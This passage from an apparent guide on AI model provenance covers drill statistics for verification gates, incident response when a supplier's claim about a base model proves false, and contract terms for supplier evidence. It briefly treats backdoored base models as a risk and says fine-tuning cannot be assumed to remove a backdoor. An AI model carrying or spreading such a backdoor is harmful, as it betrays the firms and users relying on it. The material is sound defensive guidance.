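The organiser should keep a sealed list of the test digests so that the firm can tell a drill from a real attack, and should block those digests from any server that customers can reach.

A perfect score proves less than it seems to. If the gates really missed a share *p* of false claims, the chance that they would stop all 30 in a drill is

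*(1 − p)³⁰*

If a firm's true miss rate is *p*, its chance of stopping all 30 artifacts is (1 − *p*)^30, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So a firm that stops 30 of 30 can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below roughly 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to stop 299 of 299. If the 30 artifacts are spread evenly over five gates, each gate has stopped only six, and the 95% limit on its miss rate is about 39%.

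The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the false claims the firm might face. Submitting the same wrong digest 30 times mostly tests one rule. The organiser should therefore vary the claims and add new kinds after each real incident. As another drill, the organiser can pick an approved base model and time how long the teams take to list everything made from it, since they will need that list quickly if a claim about the model proves false.

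### When a claim proves false

Suppose the publisher of the firm's 8-billion-parameter model wrote on the model card that it had trained the model from scratch. Six months after the firm's launch, the publisher admits that it started from model W, another company's model whose licence forbids commercial use. This is worse than Cursor's failure to name the base of Composer 2, because the publisher made a false statement. The files haven't changed, so digest A still matches, the publisher's signature is still valid and every automatic check still passes.

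The security lead first freezes digest A by adding it to a list of blocked digests that every gate reads. This stops new training runs and deployments but leaves the current service running. Whether to shut down the service depends on the possible harm. If W had a known backdoor, the firm should stop the service at once, but for a licence problem its lawyers may let the service run for a few more days. The platform team should keep the frozen files and their records, since the firm may need them in a dispute.

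Next, the platform team looks for every derivative of A. It searches the training and conversion records for outputs made from A, then for outputs made from those, until it finds nothing new. If the firm fine-tuned the download three times and converted each result into two formats, the team has ten digests to freeze, including A. It also has to look for adapters, merged models, copies at hosting companies, and models trained on the frozen models' answers. For models without records, it can use the ancestry tests described earlier.

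Public records would miss many of these derivatives. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models fine-tuned from 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face. They relied on the base-model field, which most uploaders leave blank, so the true number is probably higher. One flagged text classifier had 24 fine-tuned versions and appeared in 82 web applications and 449 code repositories. The firm should therefore search its own code for the model's name as well as its digest.

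The firm then has to decide whether to stop trusting only this model or everything from the same signer.

| What happened | What to stop accepting |
|---|---|
| Someone named the wrong base by mistake | The false claim; the model can return once the record is correct and the true base is acceptable |
| A thief used the signing key | Every signature made with the key since the theft, or all of them if nobody knows the date |
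| The signer lied | The signer's unsupported claims about any model |
| An attacker took over the training service | Every record the service has signed since it was last known to be secure |

The publisher in this example may have lied, or the staff who wrote the model card may not have known about W. The firm can still use the publisher's signature as good evidence of who released a file, but it should no longer accept the publisher's word about ancestry or training data. It should also recheck any other models it has from that publisher.

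To rebuild, the training team fine-tunes a different base model on the purchased dataset. The dataset is unaffected, so digest B and its approval stay valid, but the new models need new digests, records and tests. The firm could avoid rebuilding if W's owner sold it a licence and W passed the firm's other checks. A licence wouldn't help if W had a backdoor, and the firm couldn't assume that later fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

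The product team's statement to customers is still literally true, but customers may have relied on it as assurance that the firm had the right to use the model. The firm should tell them what was false, which versions and dates it affects, and when the replacement will be ready. If the firm has only an unconfirmed accusation, it can freeze the model and tell customers that it is investigating.

A firm that has published its own weights has less control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting platforms can remove a model, but developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. Copies may also reappear under other accounts, as removed repositories have before, so the notice should list the affected digests as well as the model's name.

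Finally, the firm corrects its register, bills of materials and model cards. It should keep each old entry and add a dated correction, to preserve a record of what the firm believed at launch. The old models' verification summaries will still show a pass, so the gates must check the list of blocked digests first.

### Get evidence from suppliers

These checks are easier if suppliers have agreed to provide evidence. Cyber security agencies from several allied governments updated their joint guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026. They recommend that an organisation identify its suppliers and their subcontractors, obtain bills of materials for AI and ordinary software, and write security requirements and each party's responsibilities into its contracts. They also say that suppliers at every level should report vulnerabilities and incidents. They suggest contract terms that give the customer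 audit rights, restrict the use of its data for training and require continuity of service. They leave each organisation to decide which measures matter most.

For provenance, audit rights are probably the most valuable of these, because a supplier can copy a false claim into a bill of materials. The firm could turn the general advice into specific terms:

| Contract term | What it gives the firm |
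|---|---|
| A signed list of every delivered file's digest | Proof of what the supplier delivered |
| A training record that names base models and datasets by digest | A specific claim about ancestry that someone can check |
| Access to training logs and early checkpoints, for the firm or an agreed auditor | Evidence that the training record is true |
| The licence text for every data source | Evidence of the right to use the data |
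| Retention of these records for as long as the firm uses the model | Evidence that still exists when a dispute begins |
| Notice within three days of a stolen key or a claim found to be false | Time to freeze the model |
| The same duties for subcontractors | Evidence from companies the firm has no contract with |

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports on a meeting about government software supply chains, where some participants said that buyers of proprietary software vet the company but can't see what happens inside the software. A supplier's good record is a reason to do business with it, but it isn't evidence about a particular model.

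If a supplier refuses to provide evidence, the firm should ask whether the supplier is withholding its records or never kept any. If it is withholding them, it may agree to let an independent auditor confirm the base model without revealing the rest of the records. If it has none, it could repeat the training through a service that keeps a record, or the firm could test the weights itself.

A supplier may also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the firm's losses if a claim proves false. This is useful, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. If the supplier still refuses to provide evidence, the firm should mark the claim as unverifiable and leave it out of statements to customers. It can use the model under an exception with strict limits, or buy from someone else.

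The publisher of a free open-weight model usually has no contract with the firm beyond the licence, so the firm can ask for evidence but can't insist on it. The firm should ask a paid supplier for evidence before signing a contract, when the supplier has the most reason to agree.
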